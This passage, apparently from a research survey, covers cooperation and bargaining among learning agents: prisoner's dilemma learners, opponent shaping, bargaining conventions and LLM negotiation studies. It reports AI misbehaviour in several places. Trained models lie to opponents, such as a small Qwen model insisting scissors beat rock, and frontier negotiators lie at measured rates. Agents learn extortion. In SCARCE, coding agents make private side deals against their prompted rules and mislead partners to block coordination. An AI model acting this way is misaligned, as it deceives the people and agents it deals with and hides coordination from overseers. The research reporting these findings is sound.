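When the game repeats, players can reward cooperation, but naive learners rarely discover this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested two learners whose strategies set a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. (With 3 added to every payoff, the game is the one in the first section.) The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 1/2 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but two naive learners averaged only 1.02 a round, barely more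 than the payoff from mutual defection. This is probably because they started with random strategies. A random partner is, on average, no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 1 with no later gain. Once both have learned to defect whatever happens, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

### From apple orchards to language models

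In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves. In one, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game, in which an agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, so on average they scored zero.

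Language models start with an advantage because their training has already taught them something about cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether this advantage survives reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own reward against copies of themselves in three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions relabelled A and B, every model initially earned more than the payoff from mutual defection, but its earnings gradually fell to that level during training.

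The same happened in a game with conversation, Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players privately draw rock, paper or scissors, and then share ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then each request a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Giving every coin to the winner would earn each player 50 a round on average. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but then both asked for all ten coins, which earned each an average of 27.5.

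Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

### When Q-learners with memory cooperate

Q-learners that remember the last round can learn a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov). A player using it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. Two such players cooperate indefinitely. If one of them defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

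*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can reach this strategy even if they start out always defecting. Suppose, for example, that a cooperative move still costs 1 but gives the partner 5 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation then pays 5, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 6 and cooperating alone 0. The discount factor is 0.6, and neither player explores. Initially, both players value defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4 after mutual defection. After mutual cooperation, they value defecting at 9 and cooperating at 8.

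| Phase | What both players do | The value that drives the change | When the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect every round | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 2.5 | It drops below 4 |
| 2 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 9 towards 6.25 | It drops below 8 |
| 3 | Cooperate every round | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 8 towards 12.5 | It doesn't end |

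The players try cooperation because their estimate of defection's value falls below their high starting value for cooperation, which they have not yet tested. If they had started by valuing cooperation after mutual defection at 2 instead of 4, they would have defected forever, because their estimate for defection never falls below 2.5.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that explore, if exploration and the learning rate are both small. In simulations where players chose their lower-valued action 20% of the time, no runs led to cooperation. The proof also relies on both players sharing one Q-table, so that their preferred action changes at the same time. With separate tables, one player might switch to cooperation alone, earn 0 and switch back.

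Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study two separate learners that never stop exploring. These learners move between strategies forever, so the question is how often they cooperate. For each strategy, Meylahn and Schäfer find the choice with the smallest advantage over its alternative. They assume that players stay longest with the strategy for which this smallest advantage is largest. With the payoffs above and no exploration, a player who cooperates once against constant defection loses 1. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 now and loses 4 in the next round, for a net loss of $4\delta - 1$. Cooperation is therefore more stable when $4\delta - 1$ exceeds 1, or $\delta$ exceeds 1/2.

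With exploration, the general threshold is

$$\delta^c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\right]}.$$

Here $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from defecting alone and $S$ from cooperating alone, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of moves that a player makes at random. For the payoffs above, the required discount factor rises from 0.50 without exploration to 0.63 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.83 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With the payoffs from the first section, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Under those payoffs, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 immediately and loses only 1, discounted, in the next round, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium.

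The formula is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, but it predicted well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 200 million rounds per run. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always making the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The learning rate isn't in the formula, but it helps determine how long starting values matter. When the learning rate and exploration rate were both at least 0.1, the share of time spent on each strategy mostly ended up the same whatever the starting values. At lower rates, the starting values could affect play for the whole run.

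*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that more exploration can increase cooperation when the players' actions also change the state of their environment.

### Shaping a partner's learning

A player can also choose its strategy for the effect it will have on what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' strategies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. A naive player 1 follows the gradient of $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA player instead considers what it will earn after player 2 has taken its next learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is player 2's learning rate. For a small step,

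$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2}V_1.$$

The step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because player 1's strategy affects which changes pay off for player 2. LOLA differentiates through this dependence and ignores the smaller effect of $\theta_1$ on $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$. Player 1 then moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

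The first term is the naive gradient. The second multiplies how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's strategy by how much player 1 can encourage that change.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero. Player 2 always gains 1 by defecting, whatever player 1 does, so player 1 has no way to influence what it learns. Shaping requires a strategy that reacts. Suppose player 1 responds to cooperation by cooperating with probability $a$, and always defects after a defection. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Over a long game with the payoffs from the first section, they average

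$$V_1 = 1 + 2q - aq, \qquad V_2 = 1 - q + 2aq.$$

Player 2 gains by cooperating more when $a$ is above 1/2. The naive gradient for $a$ is $-q$, so a naive player 1 reciprocates less and less, and player 2 learns to defect. LOLA adds $2\eta(2-a)$ to this gradient. At $a = q = 0.5$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the added term is 1.5, for a total of 1. A LOLA player therefore raises $a$ above 1/2, and player 2 learns to cooperate.

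In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA players averaged 1.94 a round, close to the 2 they would get from full cooperation, and learned something like tit-for-tat in 81% of runs. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when each player had to infer the other's strategy from its moves instead of reading its parameters.

### One shaper, two shapers and mixed groups

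Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners. The row player's average payoff comes first.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

A player choosing between naive learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever of the two the other player uses. Against a LOLA player, second-order LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, earns less than ordinary LOLA would. A naive learner also earns more when its partner starts shaping it, although it earns less than the partner.

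This unequal split is a mild form of extortion. Suppose player 1 in the example above fixes $a$ at 0.6. Each time player 2 cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.2 on average in the next round. A patient player 2 therefore learns to always cooperate and earns 1.2, while player 1 earns 2.4. But two players who both reciprocated only 60% of the time would soon end up defecting.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when all agents try to shape their partners' learning. Each agent played a partner over many games, long enough to observe it learning, and maximized its own total payoff across those games. Against naive learners, the agents learned extortion. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, they became cooperative, because each one's strategy pushed the other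 to cooperate more. Mixed groups of shapers and naive learners also reached cooperation, but groups made up only of shapers from the start stayed at mutual defection, because without naive learners they never learned that their own behaviour could change what a partner learned.

LOLA players can cooperate without naive learners because each models its partner as one. The modeled partner starts from the real partner's current strategy and takes a few naive learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation broke down when LOLA players looked many steps ahead. After that many steps, the modeled partner's strategy was far from the real partner's, and both players tried to extort each other.

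Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player sequential dilemma. Apples grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning takes time away from picking apples. The players can also temporarily freeze each other. The shapers trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with naive learners, the shapers got them to do more of the cleaning.

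Differences in learning speed can help sustain cooperation even when no learner deliberately shapes the others. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulates populations that have learned generous tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. After random disturbances, populations with varied learning speeds always returned to full reciprocity, while populations whose members all learned at the same speed never did in 500 simulations. Greater variation in learning speed also let cooperation survive when its benefits were smaller relative to what cooperators gave up.

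### Shaping with language models

LOLA's extra term involves every pair of the two players' parameters. For two models with seven billion weights each, that is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs. Piche and colleagues therefore used a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's advantage $A$ is how much better it turned out than the player's average. Ordinary policy-gradient learning reinforces player 1's action in round $t$ in proportion to its advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

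$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If player 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that are good for player 2. If player 1 has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt player 2. The result is reciprocity.

The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models trained in three ways.

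| Training | Against its own kind | Against a greedy model | What the greedy model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy models took advantage of them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected. This method was less reliable, though. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. The method also requires the other player's rewards during training, which a company wouldn't normally have for a rival's agent.

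Shaping can also be used selfishly. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a 2025 method that language models used to steer opponents into equilibria where the models could exploit them.

### Inferring the partner during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning, without a shaping term. They trained small recurrent networks in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with random reactions to the last round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work it out from the partner's moves and adapt within the game.

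A partner can influence this adaptation. When Weis and colleagues stopped training an agent that adapted in this way and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortioners trained against each other then moved towards cooperation, as in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, although with one of the two training algorithms some pairs later went back to defecting. In the full mixture, agents learned these behaviours at the same time and ended up cooperating.

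Cooperation collapsed when the agents trained only against other learners. It also collapsed when they knew from the start who their partner was, and so did not need to infer the partner's strategy from its moves.

Piche and colleagues' greedy language models don't clearly contradict this result. Although language models can also adapt within a conversation, these models trained only against themselves, as did the agents that defected in Weis and colleagues' comparison. Adding older versions of the same model as opponents didn't prevent greed either, perhaps because they were too similar. A more varied set of partners might prevent it, but Weis and colleagues didn't test language models.

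### Which convergence results still apply?

Bloembergen and colleagues describe independent learners as treating each other as noise in the environment. Q-learners that do this lose the single-agent guarantee mentioned in the first section. The replicator limits and no-regret theorems allow for changing opponents, but they describe learners that respond only to their own payoffs. A LOLA player's update also depends on its partner's payoffs and learning rate, so convergence results for those learners don't cover it.

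Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to learners that shape each other's learning, because it concerns players who don't use each other's payoffs. Shaping can make learning settle where naive learning doesn't. In repeated matching pennies, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA players with exact gradients reached the even mixture in 98.8% of cases, while naive learners never did.

Shaping can also move players away from an equilibrium. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's extra term may not be zero at a stable resting point of naive learning. Earlier researchers had suggested that the cause may be that LOLA is inconsistent, because each player assumes its partner is naive even when both use LOLA. In the example with $a$ and $q$, two naive players who start at zero stay there, but LOLA's extra term is $4\eta$, so a LOLA player begins to reciprocate. Leaving the equilibrium is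 an improvement here, but the formula does not guarantee that it always will be.

The prediction from external regret also fails for successful shapers. Two players who settle on tit-for-tat have high external regret, as the section on regret explained, so their average play need not approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Single-agent theory applies again if one player's strategy is frozen, because the other then faces an environment with stable rules. Piche and colleagues' naive learners found profitable responses to both of their frozen opponents, exploiting GPT-OSS-120B and cooperating with the model trained by Advantage Alignment.

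## What happens when learning agents negotiate?

Bargainers face a different problem from players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides gain from an agreement, but they want different terms. Bargaining has many equilibria, like the coordination games in the section on equilibrium selection, but in bargaining each equilibrium suits one side better than the other.

### Which split becomes the convention?

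In the Nash demand game, two players divide 100 by simultaneously naming the amount they want. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose a seller demands 70 and a buyer demands 30. If either asked for more, both would get nothing, and a player who asked for less would get less. These demands are a Nash equilibrium, and so is every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100.

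Peyton Young showed how a population might select one of these splits in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). Each round, a random member of a population of sellers meets a random member of a population of buyers. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and best-responds to it, with occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, play settles on some exact split, provided each player samples fewer than half of the rounds on record. With rare mistakes, one split is stochastically stable. As the steps between possible demands shrink, it approaches the seller's share $x$ that maximizes

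$$v_S(x)^{k_S}\; v_B(1-x)^{k_B},$$

where $v_S$ and $v_B$ are the two sides' utilities and $k_S$ and $k_B$ are their sample sizes. When the samples are equal, this is the bargaining solution that John Nash derived from abstract principles in 1950. Identical populations split equally.

Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, restates the model in a way that makes the mistakes easy to count. Suppose some buyers mistakenly demand one step $\delta$ too much. A seller who keeps demanding $x$ risks getting nothing, while one who gives way gets $x-\delta$ for certain. The seller gives way once the share of greedy demands in its sample exceeds

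$$\frac{v_S(x)-v_S(x-\delta)}{v_S(x)}.$$

The same formula applies to buyers. Suppose sellers are risk-neutral, buyers are risk-averse and value an amount $y$ at $\sqrt y$, both sides take equal samples, and demands are multiples of 5.

| Convention (seller, buyer) | Greedy demands needed before sellers give way | Greedy demands needed before buyers give way |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 10.0% | 5.1% |
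| 60, 40 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 65, 35 | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 70, 30 | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 80, 20 | 6.3% | 13.4% |

How easily a bargaining convention breaks down depends on the side that gives way more readily. An equal split breaks down when only 5.1% of the sellers in a buyer's sample demand more than half. Displacing a 65–35 split in the sellers' favor requires deviations in at least 7.4% of a sample. That is a higher threshold than for any other split, so 65–35 is the stochastically stable convention. As the increments between possible demands get smaller, the sellers' share approaches two-thirds. Buyers get less because they would rather accept a small certain loss than a small risk of getting nothing.

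Information has a similar effect. If both sides were risk-neutral but sellers took samples twice as large, sellers would again get two-thirds, because it would take twice as many mistakes to change their minds. Agastya adds a case in which players whose demands add up to less than the amount available recover part of what is left over. If sellers recover half of any remainder and buyers none, sellers end up with only a third, because they lose less by giving way and so do it sooner.

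The result survives some changes to how players reason. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents anticipate the other side's best response and respond to that. Nash's solution remains the long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play. The kind of mistake players make matters more. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several kinds in contract bargaining and finds that Nash's solution emerges if players err only by asking for more than the convention gives them. If they err in either direction, the population reaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the example with risk-averse buyers, that would lower the sellers' share from 66.7 to 61.8.

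### Why responders keep rejecting low offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. These strategies form the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response even in situations that never arise. People typically offer 40% to 50%, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Such offers can be part of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because if responders would reject anything below 40%, proposers do best to offer 40%.

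Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, used replicator dynamics to show why learning may never remove the threat to reject low offers. Proposers and responders divided 40 units, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. When every strategy started equally common, proposers ended up offering 9 units.

Proposers have a much stronger incentive to learn than responders. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31. Offering 8 would leave 32, but if 20% of responders reject it, the proposer averages only 25.6. Proposers therefore soon stop offering 8, and a responder who would reject 8 then has little incentive to learn to accept it. If one proposer in a hundred still offers 8, a responder who rejects it loses an average of 0.08 per meeting, out of earnings of about 9.

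Gale and colleagues then added a small, constant share of random strategies so that low offers would never disappear entirely. When 1% of proposers played random strategies, the outcome depended on how many responders did too.

| Random responders | Offer that proposers settled on, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

Gale and colleagues expect responders to behave more erratically than proposers, because responders have little at stake when offers are low and so have little reason to pay attention. In simulations where randomness depended on the stakes, proposers offered 9 under all 16 settings.

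*Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a later review by Akdeniz and van Veelen, concludes that bias in the random strategies is the main cause of this result. A responder who would accept 1 can only become more demanding when it switches to a random minimum between 1 and 40. Gale and colleagues had already found that offers fell when more of the random minimums were close to zero. How much responders get therefore depends on what they do when they aren't following their incentives.

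Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied individual learners who know only their own payoffs. Players choose strategies in proportion to their scores, and whatever a strategy earns is added to its score. In their simplified game, two players divide 10, and each has nine strategies. Suppose each player's scores start equal and total 10. A proposer who successfully demands 6 raises the probability of that demand from 11% to 44%. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, which raises the probability of its accepting strategy from 11% to 19%. If a responder would reject 9 but faces a moderate demand of 5, it earns 5, and its whole strategy becomes more likely, including the refusal it never had to carry out.

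Roth and Erev compared the rule with experiments in which people played ten rounds, each against a new partner. In the first round, the most common demand in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States was half. By the tenth, it was still half in Slovenia and the United States but had risen to 60% in Israel and to between 55% and 60% in Japan. Simulations that started from each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way. The rule also reproduced behaviour in a market where nine buyers bid for one seller's item. People and simulated learners both quickly reached the subgame-perfect outcome, in which the seller takes nearly everything.

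Learners in the ultimatum game could take extremely long to reach the subgame-perfect demand of 9. After 100,000 rounds from random starting points, the most common demand was between 5 and 7 in most simulations of learners that never forgot old payoffs. Learners that gradually forgot them mostly demanded 8 by then, and demanded 9 after a million rounds.

### The first trained negotiators

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained neural networks to haggle in English over a small collection of items, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. In 2022 Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained agents on records of eBay bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that Green and Plunkett's agents outperformed human buyers by opening with more extreme offers and bargaining for longer.

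Those systems had to learn to negotiate. A language model can negotiate without such training, and most studies since have used fixed models. These studies measure the models' existing habits, so they can't test theories about where learning leads.

### Tournaments between fixed models

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, with each model playing buyer and seller against every model. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and sometimes no price suited both. The most successful model opened far from its limit, then conceded enough to get agreement. It got the largest share of the surplus (the gap between the two secret limits) and reached deals most often. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures when it was the buyer.

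Some models agreed to prices that lost them money, which a developer can prevent with ordinary software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts nine language models in a market with rule-based, optimizing and trained negotiators, and uses a program to enforce each agent's price limits and the rules on concessions.

When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can also enlarge the surplus. A job candidate who cares most about the start date can trade salary for it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 transcripts from 13 models in scenarios from business-school courses. They started with 326 models and dropped, among others, those that couldn't walk away when no worthwhile deal existed. In one job negotiation, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, and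 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%. With added software that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round, Claude's figure rose to 90% and GPT-5's only to 97%.

GPT-5 also did at least as well as the students when it negotiated against them, and about 92% of those sessions ended in a deal. Some models that got strong results also lied. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, while xAI's models lied much less often.

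Prompts also affect outcomes, at least when the agents run on the same model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, then staged about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but claimed less of the value in them, while agents with dominant prompts claimed more. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms, so warm agents did better overall.

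Economic theory usually predicts that the better-informed side gains. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found the reverse with five models bargaining over cars. Under every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the seller's normalized payoff minus the buyer's.

| Model | Only the seller is informed | Only the buyer is informed | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
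| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.41 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.41 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The informed side got less with every model, possibly because informed agents make realistic offers, while uninformed agents open with extreme demands and get part of what they ask for. When neither side was informed, three of the five models split the surplus almost equally.

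### Does a stronger model get a better deal?

Anthropic tested negotiation between AI agents with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

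That market used only Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three others for comparison, and in two of them it randomly gave about half the participants a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

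The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, hardly noticed the difference. They rated their deals as fair as people represented by Opus rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. This seems to contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, but their 253 entrants had designed and tested their prompts to win, whereas the employees had mentioned their preferences in a short interview. With only 69 participants, Anthropic's experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

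*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about model strength in supply-chain bargaining. Across 240 negotiations for each combination of model and retail price, more capable models produced more balanced splits, not better ones for the buyer. But the paper lists results by model, not by pairs of strong and weak models. If both sides became more capable together, we would expect neither to gain an advantage, so this needn't conflict with Anthropic's result.

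### Agents that learn across negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, first by having them imitate synthetic negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored the deal rate but reversed some of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame this loss on the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

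The fixed opponent may also have contributed. Refusing a poor offer can bring a better one later in the same negotiation, but an opponent that never learns will open the next negotiation just as before. In Gale and colleagues' model, by contrast, responders get good offers only because proposers have learned what responders reject.

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to hold out for better prices, even if they close fewer deals. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter seller that closed deals on 64.7% of items, compared with 78.1% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It still captured more surplus than any general-purpose model in the comparison because it held out for better prices.

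When both sides learn, the outcome depends heavily on the rule for disagreements. The greedy models in Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split game could ask for every coin without risk, because players still received a proportional share when their combined requests were too high. In the Nash demand game, two such players would get nothing, and neither could gain unless the other asked for less.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the human entrants did the learning. They saw how their agents had performed in a preliminary round and rewrote their prompts for the final.

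### Has a norm of division emerged?

Young's prediction concerns populations whose members learn from past bargains, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on such a population of language models. The naming games come closest. Bin Tareaf's agents agreed on a name 2 to 28 times faster than the agents in a classic simple model, but no name favoured one partner over the other. Buyers and sellers want different prices, so a population of them might take much longer to agree, or might not agree at all.

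Smaller groups sometimes invent rules for sharing. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents competed for scarce resources over long projects. Their prompts told them to allocate resources mainly by bidding, but some agents made side agreements in private channels, such as a "standing alternation for the rest of this subrun". Others gave different partners inconsistent information to stop them from coordinating. Taking turns gives each agent an equal share over time if the turns are equally valuable. Young's players couldn't adopt this rule because they meet strangers and consider only the current round. Turn-taking is closer to the cooperation that the folk theorem allows between partners who keep meeting.

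An equal split is weak evidence for any one theory, because Young's model predicts it when the two sides are alike, and a simple fairness rule or a habit the agents picked up in training would also produce it. Such habits needn't match how people bargain. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested models' predictions against 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games. It concludes that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant moves it towards how people are supposed to behave and away from how they actually behave.

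Unequal splits are more informative. In the supply-chain study, the buyer's share rose from 39.9% to 52.7% when the surplus tripled. Nash's solution, with the utilities in the example above, would give the same percentages for a surplus of any size, and so would a fixed rule of fairness. The agents may instead have been reacting to the prices in the prompt, such as the retail price.

A direct test of Young's model would let one population of agents see more past demands than the other. If sellers saw a random ten of the buyers' past demands and buyers saw only five of the sellers', otherwise identical risk-neutral agents should eventually settle near 67–33 in the sellers' favor, while a fairness norm would keep them at 50–50. The used-car result doesn't resolve this, because its informed agents knew more about the current bargain, not about the outcomes of earlier ones. The test would also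 have to run long enough for mistakes to overturn any initial habit of splitting equally.
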